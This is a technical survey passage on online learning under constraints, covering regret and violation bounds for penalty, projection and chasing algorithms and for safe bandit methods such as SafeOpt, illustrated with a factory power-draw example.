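$$\tilde f_t = \frac{f_t}{2GD}, \qquad \tilde g_t = \frac{[g_t]_+}{2GD}.$$

It then keeps a running total of the violation, $Q_t = Q_{t-1} + \tilde g_t(x_t)$, starting from $Q_0 = 0$. Unlike a virtual queue, this total never falls. A potential function turns it into a penalty:

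$$\Phi(q) = e^{\lambda q} - 1, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2\sqrt T}.$$

The artificial loss, called a surrogate, weights the constraint by the slope of the potential at the current total:

$$\hat f_t(x) = \tilde f_t(x) + \Phi'(Q_t)\,\tilde g_t(x).$$

The potential is convex, so in each round it rises by no more than its slope at the new total multiplied by the increase in the total:

$$\Phi(Q_t) - \Phi(Q_{t-1}) \;\le\; \Phi'(Q_t)\,\tilde g_t(x_t).$$

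Now add the round's regret, $\tilde f_t(x_t) - \tilde f_t(x^\star)$, to both sides. Since $\tilde g_t(x^\star) = 0$, the right-hand side becomes $\hat f_t(x_t) - \hat f_t(x^\star)$, the round's regret on the surrogate. Summing over all rounds gives

$$\Phi(Q_T) + R_T \;\le\; \hat R_T ,$$

where $R_T$ is the regret on the rescaled losses and $\hat R_T$ is the regret on the surrogates. A learner with low regret on the surrogates therefore controls regret and violation together.

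For this job, Sinha and Vaze use AdaGrad, a version of gradient descent that shortens its steps as the squared gradients accumulate. Its regret is at most $\sqrt 2\, D\sqrt{\sum_t \|\nabla_t\|^2}$, where $\nabla_t$ is the surrogate's gradient at $x_t$. After the rescaling, this gradient has length at most $(1+\Phi'(Q_t))/(2D)$. Because neither $Q_t$ nor the slope of $\Phi$ ever decreases, the last slope is the largest, and a little algebra gives

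$$\Phi(Q_T) + R_T \;\le\; \sqrt T + \Phi'(Q_T)\sqrt T .$$

For the exponential potential, $\Phi'(Q_T)\sqrt T$ equals $\tfrac12 e^{\lambda Q_T}$. Moving it to the left-hand side leaves

$$R_T + \tfrac12\, e^{\lambda Q_T} \;\le\; \sqrt T + 1 .$$

Both bounds follow from this inequality. The exponential is positive, so $R_T \le \sqrt T + 1$. For the violation, we need to know how negative the regret can be. On the rescaled losses, no action can beat another by more than 1/2 in a single round, so $R_T \ge -T/2$. The exponential term is then at most $\sqrt T + 1 + T/2$, which Sinha and Vaze round up to $1 + 2T$. Taking logarithms gives $Q_T \le 2\sqrt T \ln(2(1+2T))$. Multiplying by $2GD$ undoes the rescaling:

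$$\mathrm{Regret}_t \le 2GD(\sqrt t + 1) \ \text{ for all } t\le T, \qquad V^{\mathrm{hard}}_T \le 4GD\,\ln\!\big(2(1+2T)\big)\sqrt T .$$

The regret bound holds at every round up to the horizon because the same argument works if we stop at round $t$.

The improvement over $T^{3/4}$ comes from the exponential potential. With $\Phi(q) = q^2$ and a weight $V$ on the loss, the inequality we had before inserting the exponential would be $Q_T^2 + V R_T \le 2Q_T\sqrt T + V\sqrt T$. To keep the regret at order $\sqrt T$, $V$ has to be of order $\sqrt T$ too. A possible gain of order $T$ from violating the constraint then allows $Q_T$ to reach order $T^{3/4}$, as in the analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues. With the exponential potential, the same gain enters a bound on $e^{\lambda Q_T}$ instead of $Q_T^2$, so it adds only a logarithm to the bound on $Q_T$.

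### The bound in numbers

Suppose $G = D = 1$. Some action is always safe and no action is more than one unit away from it, so each round adds at most 1 to the violation. The total violation after $T$ rounds is therefore at most $T$, even for a learner that ignores the constraint.

| Rounds | Regret bound | Violation bound | Largest possible violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 240 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 202 | 4,239 | 10,000 |
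| 1,000,000 | 2,002 | 60,807 | 1,000,000 |

The violation bound first drops below $T$ at 1,135 rounds. Changing $G$ or $D$ does not change this threshold, because both the bound and the largest possible violation are proportional to $GD$. The proof rounds $\sqrt T + 1 + T/2$ up to $1+2T$, and keeping the original expression lowers the threshold to about 700 rounds. RECOO's bound for changing constraints has a constant of at least 8.25 when $F$, the Lipschitz constant of the losses, is also 1. It is uninformative for about the first 4,600 rounds and reaches about 261,000 after a million rounds.

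At the factory, the draw ranges from 0 to 100 kilowatts, so $D = 100$. If the loss changes by at most one unit per kilowatt, then $G = 1$, and the violation bound after a year of 8,760 hours is about 392,000 kilowatt-hours. This bound averages about 45 kilowatt-hours of violation per hour, at a site where the hourly allowance might be 40 or 60.

The real violation can come close to such figures because the exponential penalty starts very low. Suppose a learner picks a number between 0 and 1 for 10,000 rounds, with the loss $-x$ and the constraint $x \le 0$ in every round, so only $x = 0$ is safe. The constraint's weight relative to the loss is $\Phi'(Q_t) = e^{Q_t/200}/200$, which starts at 0.005. While this weight is below 1, the loss affects the learner's updates more than the constraint does, so the learner moves to $x = 1$ by the third round and stays there. The weight reaches 1 only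 after a hard violation of about 2,120, half of the theorem's bound. By then, the learner has taken the most dangerous action for about a fifth of the run, although it could have identified the safe action after the first round.

Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, report that Vaze and Sinha later constructed a one-dimensional case in which the algorithm's violation is actually of order $\sqrt T \log T$. Balasundaram et al. attribute this to the fact that the algorithm does not take into account the geometry of the safe actions.

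### Projecting onto every constraint so far

Vaze and Sinha (2025), in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, proposed an algorithm that uses this geometry. The learner stores every constraint it has seen and keeps track of the set of actions that satisfy all of them,

$$S_t = \{x : g_1(x)\le 0,\ \dots,\ g_t(x)\le 0\}.$$

After each round, it takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss and projects the result onto this set:

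$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S_t}\big(x_t - \eta_t \nabla f_t(x_t)\big), \qquad \eta_t = \frac{D}{G\sqrt t}.$$

The sets are nested because each new constraint can only remove actions. Under common feasibility, every set contains the comparator, so the usual proof for gradient descent still gives regret of order $\sqrt T$. The learner violates the constraint in round $t$ only if the new constraint removes the action it has just played. The violation is then at most $G$ times the distance from that action to $S_t$.

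In one dimension, $S_t$ is an interval. If the learner's action is a distance $p$ outside the new interval, the interval has shrunk by at least $p$. These distances add up to at most the original length, so the hard violation is at most $GD$, no matter how long the run is. At the factory, this comes to 100 kilowatt-hours over the controller's lifetime, compared with 392,000 for a single year with the exponential penalty.

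The drawback of this guarantee is that the controller keeps obeying every past limit. After one afternoon with an allowance of 10 kilowatts, it never draws more than 10 again, and its regret stays low only because the comparator must obey the same limit. Because $S_t$ may be the intersection of as many sets as there have been rounds, the projection can also take much more computation than in Sinha and Vaze's algorithm, which projects onto one simple set.

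The one-dimensional argument extends to some sets in higher dimensions. If every $S_t$ is an axis-aligned box, for instance because each machine has its own power limit, the argument applies to each coordinate separately. Vaze and Sinha proved that the violation stays constant for these boxes and for spheres. For general shapes, their bound depends on a quantity that measures how the particular sets shrink. They had no universal limit on this quantity, so their learner switches to the 2024 algorithm if the quantity grows too large. Their worst-case guarantee was therefore still of order $\sqrt T \log T$.

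General shapes are harder because a constraint can cut off a thin corner and leave almost all of the set intact. The losses can then pull the learner into another corner, which the next constraint can cut off. Balasundaram and colleagues limited the resulting violation in two dimensions by tracking both the area and the perimeter of $S_t$. Suppose a cut leaves the action a distance $p$ outside the new set. Let $w$ be the length, inside the old set, of the line that passes through the nearest point of the new set and is perpendicular to the direction of the projection.

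- The cut removes a triangle with base $w$ and height $p$, so the area falls by at least $pw/2$.
- It also shortens the boundary, so the perimeter falls by at least $\sqrt{p^2 + w^2/4} - w/2$.

Wide cuts remove a lot of area, and narrow cuts remove a lot of perimeter. When $w$ is at least $p$, the perimeter falls by at least $p^2/(2w)$. Multiplying this by the reduction in area cancels $w$ and leaves at least $p^3/4$. If there are $T$ equal cuts, each can remove at most $1/T$ of the original area and $1/T$ of the original perimeter, so $p^3$ is at most of order $D^3/T^2$. Each $p$ is then at most of order $D/T^{2/3}$, and the $T$ cuts total at most order $DT^{1/3}$. The same bound holds for unequal cuts. Cuts with $w$ smaller than $p$ add only a constant to the total, because each shortens the perimeter by at least $p/2$.

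The resulting bound on hard violation is $4GD\,T^{1/3}$. With $G = D = 1$, it is about 19 after 100 rounds and 400 after a million. The exponential penalty's bound after a million rounds is 60,807. According to Balasundaram and colleagues, researchers had widely believed that in two or more dimensions, no learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ could keep its violation below order $\sqrt T$.

In *How to keep constraints satisfied while learning online*, Sarkar and Sinha (May 2026) extended the analysis to any number of dimensions, using a property called self-contraction. A path is self-contracted if it never moves further away from any point it will later reach. Repeated projection onto nested sets produces such a path, and a self-contracted path in a bounded region has finite length. The gradient steps can undo some of the projections' progress, but their total length is only of order $\sqrt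 T$. Sarkar and Sinha proved that the violation has the same order, which removes the logarithm from the 2024 rate.

The gain is larger for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. Gradient descent can then take much shorter steps, whose lengths add up to order $\log T$. Sinha and Vaze's 2024 algorithm has regret of order $\log T$ for such losses but a violation of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. With projection, regret and violation are both of order $\log T$.

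These rates leave out a factor that depends on the dimension. Sarkar and Chakrabartty (2026), in *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets*, put it at order $d^{d/2}$ in $d$ dimensions, which is 2 for $d=2$ and 100,000 for $d=10$. A violation bound of $100{,}000\sqrt T$ falls below $T$ only after ten billion rounds, or more than a million years of hourly decisions.

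### Lower bounds and dimension

In March 2026, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze conjectured that the projection algorithm's violation in two dimensions is constant. They disproved this in July in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*, which constructs a case for every dimension $d \ge 2$ in which the violation is at least of order $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$.

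In two dimensions, the construction uses about $\sqrt T$ concentric circles, with the outermost twice as large as the innermost. About $T^{1/4}$ points lie on each circle, and the learner starts at one of them. The adversary reveals a constraint that cuts off only this point, along a line touching the next smaller circle, so the learner incurs a violation of order $1/\sqrt T$. The adversary then chooses losses that lead the learner to move to the neighbouring point, which is still safe, and cuts that off as well. When all the points on a circle have been cut off, the process repeats on the next circle. There are about $T^{3/4}$ cuts, so the total violation is of order $T^{3/4}/\sqrt T = T^{1/4}$.

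For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that means 100 circles with 10 points each and 1,000 cuts in total, or one every 10 rounds. The learner needs the time between cuts to reach the next point, because its steps get shorter as the run goes on.

The following table compares the best proven limits on the projection algorithm's worst-case violation, leaving out factors that depend only on the dimension.

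| Dimension | At least of order | At most of order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | constant |
| 2 | $T^{1/4}$ | $T^{1/3}$ |
| 3 | $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| 10 | $T^{0.45}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |

As the dimension increases, the lower exponent approaches 1/2, so a sharper analysis of this algorithm could improve on Sarkar and Sinha's exponent only slightly in high dimensions. A different algorithm might still do better.

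Sinha and Vaze had also proved in 2024 that for any horizon $T$ and any learner, there is a problem in which both the regret and the hard violation are at least of order $\sqrt T$. This lower bound doesn't contradict the $T^{1/3}$ result, because the problem in their proof has at least $T$ dimensions. For a year of hourly decisions, the learner would have to set at least 8,760 numbers every hour. With $d < T$ dimensions, their construction gives a bound of order only $\sqrt d$. Balasundaram and colleagues combined it with the standard lower bound for unconstrained learning and concluded that regret must be at least of order $\sqrt T$ and violation at least of order $\sqrt d$. In two dimensions, $\sqrt d$ is a constant, so this combined bound allows a violation of $T^{1/3}$ or even a constant one.

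An auditor therefore needs to know the dimension of the action as well as the number of rounds. A violation bound far below $\sqrt T$ is plausible for a controller with one or two settings. But when the action has more dimensions than there are rounds, no algorithm can guarantee such a bound in the worst case while also keeping its regret below order $\sqrt T$.

### Accepting more regret

A designer who prioritizes safety can accept more regret in exchange for a smaller violation. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) gives an algorithm in which a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 controls this tradeoff. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order $\sqrt{dT} + T^\beta$ and the hard violation is of order $dT^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta = 3/4$ and a million rounds, ignoring $d$ and the logarithms, the violation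 is about 32 and the regret is about 32,000, or 0.03 per round. At $\beta = 1/2$, both are about 1,000.

Sinha and Vaze first solve a simpler problem in which the learner divides its weight among $N$ fixed options, called experts. The violation in this problem grows only with $\ln N$. They then cover the whole action set with a fine grid and treat each grid point as an expert. The grid has about $T^d$ points, so $\ln N \approx d\ln T$, which explains the factor $d$ in the violation. The method is slow because the learner has to update every grid point in every round, and with two dimensions and 10,000 rounds there are roughly a hundred million points. If the losses and constraints are smooth (their slopes change gradually), an efficient gradient method achieves a similar tradeoff.

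Sarkar and Chakrabartty obtained another version in September 2026, using a learner that directly controls how far it moves. After each round, the learner selects a point $z_t$ in $S_t$ and plays it in the next round. Since $z_t$ satisfies the constraint just revealed, the violation in round $t$ is at most $G\,\|z_t - z_{t-1}\|$, and the total violation is at most $G$ times the length of the learner's path.

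To keep the path short, the learner uses a chaser, a rule for following a shrinking set with little movement. The path of a chaser is at most $\rho_d$ times as long as the shortest path that someone could have planned with full knowledge of the sets, and the best known $\rho_d$ is of order $\sqrt{d\log(1+d)}$. A chaser takes no account of the losses, so the learner tests each point it proposes. It accepts the point if the accumulated loss stays at or below a benchmark, which is the minimum over $S_t$ of

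$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|x - z_0\|^2 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} f_s(x).$$

If the test fails, the learner jumps to the action that attains this minimum and restarts the chaser there. A larger $\lambda$ makes the benchmark more lenient and limits how far the jumps can go. Writing $P_T$ for the length of the whole path, Sarkar and Chakrabartty prove that

$$P_T \le \rho_d D + \frac{2G\rho_d^2\,T}{\lambda}, \qquad \mathrm{Regret}_T \le \frac{\lambda D^2}{2} + GP_T, \qquad V^{\mathrm{hard}}_T \le GP_T .$$

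With $\lambda = 2G\rho_d\sqrt T/D$, regret and violation are both of order $GD\rho_d\sqrt T$, with no logarithm and no factor of $d^{d/2}$. Since the inequalities hold for every positive $\lambda$, the designer can instead choose $\lambda = 2G\rho_d^2\,T^{\beta}/D$. The violation is then at most $GD(T^{1-\beta} + \rho_d)$, while the regret contains a term $GD\rho_d^2\,T^\beta$. With $G = D = 1$ and a million rounds, the violation is at most $1{,}000 + \rho_d$ for $\beta = 1/2$ and about $32 + \rho_d$ for $\beta = 3/4$. This result is consistent with the general lower bound because the remainder $\rho_d$ exceeds order $\sqrt T$ as soon as the dimension reaches $T$.

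This learner must compute an exact minimum over all past constraints in every round. It is an open question whether a learner that uses only projections or gradients can match its dependence on the dimension. Raising $\beta$ cannot reduce the violation to zero, because the learner chooses its first action before seeing any constraint.

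## Learners that stay safe in every round

Most of the learners described so far will break the constraint at some point. A learner that has to be safe from the first round usually starts from an action known to be safe. It also assumes that the constraint is fixed and comes from a known class of functions, so that a measurement at one action gives information about others. Because the measurements are noisy, the safety guarantee holds only with high probability.

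### Acting on the worst case

The learner keeps a confidence set, which contains every constraint function that is still plausible given its measurements. In each round, it plays only actions that would be safe under every function in the set. If the true function is in the set, the chosen action is safe. As new measurements rule out some of the functions, the learner can choose from more actions.

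Suppose the factory has to limit the temperature of its transformer. Let $x$ be the power draw in units of 100 kilowatts, and let $a x$ be the temperature rise as a share of the permitted rise, so the constraint is $a x \le 1$. The true value of $a$ is 2, so the true limit is 50 kilowatts. The controller is given only the bound $a \le 5$. A draw of 20 kilowatts is safe for any $a$ within that bound, so the controller starts there.

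Each temperature reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing a reading at $x = 0.2$ by 0.2 gives an estimate of $a$ with a standard deviation of 0.5, and averaging $n$ readings reduces this to $0.5/\sqrt n$. With a confidence multiplier of 3, the controller allows for values of $a$ up to $1.5/\sqrt n$ above its estimate. If the estimate happens to be exactly 2 throughout, the controller can certify these draws:

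| Readings at 20 kW | Largest plausible $a$ | Certified draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 kW |
| 1 | 3.5 | 29 kW |
| 4 | 2.75 | 36 kW |
| 25 | 2.3 | 43 kW |
| 100 | 2.15 | 47 kW |

The controller learns faster if it raises the draw as soon as it can, because a higher draw heats the transformer more while the noise stays the same. If it always uses the largest certified draw, it can certify a slightly higher draw after eight readings than it could after 25 readings at 20 kilowatts.

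A multiplier of 3 is a little too low for a real guarantee. It covers a single estimate about 99.7 per cent of the time, but the controller relies on a new estimate every hour, and one bad estimate can be enough to overheat the transformer. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, use a standard formula that covers all rounds at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

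$$\beta_t = R\sqrt{d\,\log\frac{1+(t-1)L^2/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt\lambda\,S .$$

Here $R$ is the noise level, $d$ the dimension, $L$ the largest size of an action and $S$ the known upper limit on the unknown parameter. The constant $\lambda$ stabilizes the estimate. For the transformer, with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the formula gives a multiplier of about 4.6 after 25 readings, and the certified draw falls from 43 to 41 kilowatts. The multiplier then grows to only about 5.3 after 10,000 hours.

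The per-round guarantee holds from the first hour, while some of the earlier bounds on total violation give no information about the factory for months or years. But the learner's caution increases its regret, because it has to pass up good actions until it can certify that they are safe.

### Safe linear bandits

A linear bandit is a learner that receives noisy bandit feedback and whose expected loss or reward is an unknown linear function of its action. In the safe version, the constraint is also linear.

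The learner of Amani and colleagues observes a noisy loss with mean $\mu^\top x_t$ and must keep $\mu^\top B x_t \le c$, where $B$ and $c$ are known but $\mu$ is not. It never measures the constraint directly, but the losses provide information about $\mu$ and therefore about the constraint. It begins with a phase of random actions, chosen from those that would be safe for every $\mu$ of length at most $S$. After that, it admits an action only if the action is safe for every $\mu$ in its confidence set, and it ranks the admitted actions by their loss under the most favourable $\mu$ in that set. This optimistic ranking leads it to try actions that might turn out to be good.

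Without a safety constraint, optimism is enough to keep regret low, since the best action is always available. Here the learner may not yet have certified the best safe action, $x^\star$. Amani and colleagues call the resulting extra loss the "regret of safety". Its size depends on the safety gap, the slack that the best action leaves in the constraint:

$$\Delta = c - \mu^\top B x^\star .$$

If the gap is positive, the learner can certify the best action after a limited number of measurements. Suppose the factory's ideal draw is 40 kilowatts because more power would save no further work. The constraint value there is 0.8, so the gap is 0.2, and nine readings at 20 kilowatts certify this draw. An ideal draw of 45 kilowatts has a gap of 0.1 and needs 46 readings, while one of 47.5 kilowatts has a gap of 0.05 and needs 204. The general formula also has $\Delta^2$ in the denominator. When the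 learner knows a positive gap, the random phase needs only on the order of $\log T$ rounds, and total regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms.

When the gap is zero, the certified set approaches the best action but never includes it. A random phase of $T'$ rounds adds regret of order $T'$ and leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt{T'}$ in each later round, or $T/\sqrt{T'}$ in total. The two are equal when $T' = T^{2/3}$, so the regret is also of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. Over the factory's year of 8,760 hours, this is 425, ignoring constants, compared with 94 for $\sqrt T$. The same rate applies if the gap is positive but unknown. Amani and colleagues also tried estimating the gap during the random phase and ending the phase early if the gap seemed large. This worked better in simulations, but they did not prove a better rate.

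Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, achieve a rate of $\sqrt T$ even when the best action is exactly at the limit. Their learner also receives a noisy measurement of the constraint value $a^\top x_t$, which must not exceed a known limit $b$. It keeps two sets of actions:

$$P_t = \{x : \hat a_t^\top x + \beta_t \|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le b\}, \qquad O_t = \{x : \hat a_t^\top x - \beta_t \|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le b\}.$$

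The pessimistic set $P_t$ contains the actions that are safe under every plausible constraint, and the optimistic set $O_t$ contains those that are safe under at least one. The term $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ measures how uncertain the estimate is at $x$, and it shrinks as the learner plays similar actions. In the transformer example, it equals $x/(0.2\sqrt n)$ after $n$ readings at 0.2.

The learner finds the most promising action in $O_t$ and scales it down towards zero until it is in $P_t$. With two machines, the most promising action might send 60 kilowatts to the first and 20 to the second. If the controller can certify only half of that as safe, it sends 30 and 10. Because the ratio is unchanged, the controller learns from the reading about the combination that looked promising, and it can certify a larger amount next time. The method requires that scaling down any allowed action gives another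 allowed action.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every action is safe and the regret is at most

$$2\,\frac{\|\theta\|+S_a}{b}\,\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda d}\Big)},$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown reward vector and $S_a$ is the known upper limit on the length of $a$. Up to logarithms, this is of order $(d/b)\sqrt T$. The constraint value of the zero action is 0, so $b$ is the safety margin at the starting point. A start with half the margin doubles this part of the bound.

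In the one-dimensional example, we can also estimate the regret directly if the reward is the draw itself. Near the limit, the certified draw is about $0.15/\sqrt t$ below 0.5 after $t$ readings, and these shortfalls add up to about $0.3\sqrt T$. After 10,000 hours, this is 30 units out of a possible 5,000. The theorem's bound is far looser. With $S_a = 5$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it is about 28,000 units, which is more than the 5,000 units of regret from never drawing any power. An auditor who cares only about safety can ignore this looseness, because it affects only the regret bound.

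Hutchinson and colleagues obtain better rates in special cases. If the best direction beats all others by a known amount, their learner identifies it after relatively few rounds, and the main term of the regret no longer depends on the dimension. If only a few directions are possible, another algorithm reduces the factor $d$ to $\sqrt d$. In their simulation with ten directions, however, the original algorithm had the lower regret.

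Safety can also require extra measurements when the aim is only to find the best action and losses along the way don't matter. Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, found that their learner needs them for an initial phase in which it explores only actions known to be safe.

### Protecting a baseline

Sometimes the reward itself must not fall too low. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2020) give the example of a doctor looking for a better combination of treatments. The best combination known so far serves as a baseline, and no patient should receive one that is expected to do much worse. The learner knows that the baseline's expected reward is at least $b_0$ and must keep the expected reward in every round above a threshold $b < b_0$. Khezeli and Bitar describe the difference $b_0 - b$ as an exploration budget.

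The learner uses this budget by mixing the baseline with a random alternative. Suppose the baseline earns 10, the threshold is 9, and the alternative could earn as little as −10. Since the reward is linear, a mixture with a share $w$ of the alternative earns at least $10 - 20w$, so $w$ can be at most 5 per cent. Once measurements rule out rewards below zero for the alternative, the share can rise to 10 per cent. The learner switches to the combination that looks best overall as soon as a lower confidence bound on that combination's reward exceeds the threshold. The learner's expected regret is of order $\sqrt T\log T$.

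Their definition of safety sets a separate risk for each round. A risk of 1 per cent per round would allow about 88 unsafe rounds on average over 8,760 rounds. To be safe for the whole run with probability $1-\delta$, the learner has to choose risks that add up to no more than $\delta$.

Conservative bandits, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, protect the same kind of baseline less strictly. Only the cumulative reward has to keep up. In the linear version by Kazerouni and colleagues, as Khezeli and Bitar present it, the learner must satisfy

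$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t} r_k \ge (1-\alpha)\,t\,b_0 \ \text{ for all } t\Big) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $r_k$ is the expected reward of the action in round $k$ and $\alpha$ is the share of the baseline's reward that the learner may give up. A learner of this type plays an uncertain action only if its total would stay above the required level even in the worst plausible case. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

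With $b_0 = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, nine rounds of the baseline earn 90, which is also the total required after ten rounds. The learner can therefore risk an action worth nothing in the tenth round. If the constraint value is the required 9 minus the reward, it is −1 in each of the first nine rounds and +9 in the tenth. The terminal violation is zero after every round, but the budget violation and the hard violation are both 9. A company testing web page designs could accept that outcome, but the tenth patient in a medical trial could not. Khezeli and Bitar's rule would forbid the action because its reward is below 9. Any learner that stays above 9 in every round also satisfies the cumulative requirement, but the reverse is not true.

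### SafeOpt

Many constraints are not linear. A robot's performance may depend on its controller settings in a way nobody can write down, although similar settings usually give similar results. Sui and colleagues developed SafeOpt for such problems in 2015. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm's general form. SafeOpt looks for the maximum of an unknown function $f$ and may only try settings $x$ where $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$. It needs a few settings known to be safe and a known Lipschitz constant for $f$.

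SafeOpt models $f$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$ for every setting, including those not yet tried. The lower and upper confidence bounds are $\mu_t(x) \pm \beta_t\sigma_t(x)$. Each round then has four steps:

1. Find the safe set. A setting belongs to it if the lower bound at some setting already known to be safe, minus the largest possible drop between the two, is still at least $h$.
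2. Find the expanders, the safe settings where a good result could add new settings to the safe set.
3. Find the maximizers, the safe settings that could still be the best one.
4. Try the expander or maximizer with the widest gap between its confidence bounds, and update the model.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and $f$ changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting. If the lower bound at setting 1.0 is 0.6, every setting within 0.3 of it is safe, because $f$ cannot drop by more than 0.6 over that distance. If the upper bound at setting 1.0 is 1.0, further measurements might show that settings up to 0.5 away are safe, so setting 1.0 is probably an expander. Any setting with an upper bound below 0.6 is not a maximizer, because setting 1.0 is certain to be better. It may still be worth trying as an expander if it lies near the edge of the safe set.

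With high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and converges to the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best safe setting overall. If unsafe settings separate two safe regions, SafeOpt stays in the region where it started, even if the other is much better. According to Amani and colleagues, the early algorithms of this type, unlike the linear methods, had no regret bounds. They are also hard to use with many parameters because they search a grid.

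The safety guarantee depends on $\beta_t$, and the usual formula for $\beta_t$ requires a known upper limit on a norm of $f$. This norm, defined by the chosen model, measures how strongly $f$ can vary. Fiedler and colleagues argue that the limit is very difficult to obtain in practice. Implementations have typically used rules of thumb for $\beta_t$ instead, which invalidate the guarantee.

### When safe learning is possible

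In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) asked which classes of constraint functions let a learner stay safe in every round and still have low regret. In their setting, an adversary chooses the losses, which the learner sees in full after each round. The constraint function is fixed but unknown, and the learner receives noisy measurements of it.

Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm uses the same optimistic and pessimistic sets as that of Hutchinson and colleagues. An ordinary online learner proposes an action from the optimistic set, ignoring the uncertainty about safety. A mapping then replaces the proposal with an action from the pessimistic set. For linear constraints, the mapping scales the proposal down, and regret is of order $(d/b)\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, even with adversarial losses. They report that the best earlier rate for this problem was $T^{2/3}$.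 For general classes, they prove that a suitable algorithm exists but give no practical way to run it.

The regret depends on how much more loss the safe replacement incurs than the proposal, and on how much information the replacement provides about the constraint. A higher loss is acceptable if the constraint is still very uncertain at the replacement, because measuring it there reduces the uncertainty, and for many classes a learner can be badly wrong only a limited number of times. The regret can grow large if replacements incur much higher losses and provide no information.

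In the simplest case, the constraint is linear, $a^\top x \le 0$, and only the zero action is known to be safe. The constraint value at zero is 0 for every $a$, so measuring it gives no information about $a$. The learner can therefore never confirm that another action is safe and must play zero in every round. In the transformer example, this corresponds to a permitted temperature rise of zero. The bound of order $(d/b)\sqrt T$ is consistent with this, since it grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero.

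Sridharan and Yoo's lower bound generalizes the example. Suppose there is a set of actions with three properties:

- Every action in the set is safe.
- Knowing the exact constraint value of every action in the set would not certify any action outside it.
- Every action in the set has a loss at least $c$ higher than that of the best safe action.

If the learner starts with this set, its regret is at least $cT$. However many measurements it takes inside the set, every action outside remains unsafe under at least one plausible constraint function. A learner with a safety guarantee therefore cannot leave the set, and it loses at least $c$ in every round. Sridharan and Yoo also prove that, in the limit of long runs, a learner gets stuck in this way whenever the loss from safe replacements keeps exceeding the value of the information they provide, no matter which mapping it uses.

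Suppose a machine has two modes. Mode A is known to be safe, while mode B is cheaper to run but might be unsafe. Two constraint functions are plausible, and B is safe under only one. If both functions give A the same value, no number of trials in mode A can show which is right. If their values for A differ by 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 36 trials reduces the standard error to a sixth of that difference. The midpoint between the two values is then three standard errors from each, so the learner can usually tell which function is right and therefore whether B is safe.

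A learner that only needs its total violation to be sublinear can avoid the problem by playing the optimistic proposals directly. In the example with two modes, it would try mode B and soon find out whether B is safe. Sridharan and Yoo prove that regret and total violation are both sublinear under their other assumptions, without any condition on the starting set, so only per-round safety requires an informative safe start.

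### Constraints that change slowly

The confidence sets above combine measurements from the whole run, which makes sense only if the constraint stays the same. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, study constraints that change, with full feedback after every round. Their main assumption is a known limit $\nu$ on how much the constraint can change between rounds:

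$$\max_x |g_t(x) - g_{t-1}(x)| \le \nu .$$

This setting has no noise, so the learner is certain to be safe in round $t$ if it satisfies the previous constraint with a margin of $\nu$. If $g_{t-1}(x_t) \le -\nu$, then $g_t(x_t) \le g_{t-1}(x_t) + \nu \le 0$.

If the factory's allowance changes by at most 2 kilowatts per hour and was 50 in the last hour, the controller can safely draw 48. Unlike the projection methods that satisfy every past constraint, it can raise the draw again when the sun returns. The draw never has to be more than 4 kilowatts below the current allowance, with 2 for the controller's margin and up to 2 for any increase since the last reading.

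The simpler of Hamoud and colleagues' two algorithms plays the action that would have been best in the previous round with this margin. The second is easier to compute and uses a penalty on violations, like the methods for long-term constraints. The penalty must never be too low, so the algorithm lowers it in small steps when the margin is larger than necessary and raises it in much larger steps when the margin is too small. An ordinary learning rate, which is constant or shrinks over time, would not guarantee safety.

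The theorem has several further conditions. The learner knows a safe first action, and in every round some action satisfies the constraint with a margin of at least a fixed $G$. The losses are strongly convex, and both losses and constraints are smooth and have known Lipschitz constants. Common feasibility is not necessary, because the comparator can change too. It is the best safe action of each individual round, which is more demanding than any fixed action. Let $V_f$ be the total change in the losses over the run and $V_g = \nu T$ the maximum total change in the constraints. Regret is then of order

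$$\sqrt{(V_f + V_g)\,T}.$$

If $V_f$ and $V_g$ are both 100 after 10,000 rounds, this is about 1,400, ignoring constants. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the simpler algorithm's regret is of order $(V_f+V_g)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or about 2,700. The second algorithm's regret is of order $(V_f+V_g)^{1/7}T^{6/7}$, or about 5,700.

The theorem guarantees sublinear regret only if $V_f$ and $V_g$ are sublinear. Under a constant limit of 2 kilowatts per hour, $V_g$ grows in proportion to $T$. The controller remains safe, but the theorem no longer shows that its average regret goes to zero.

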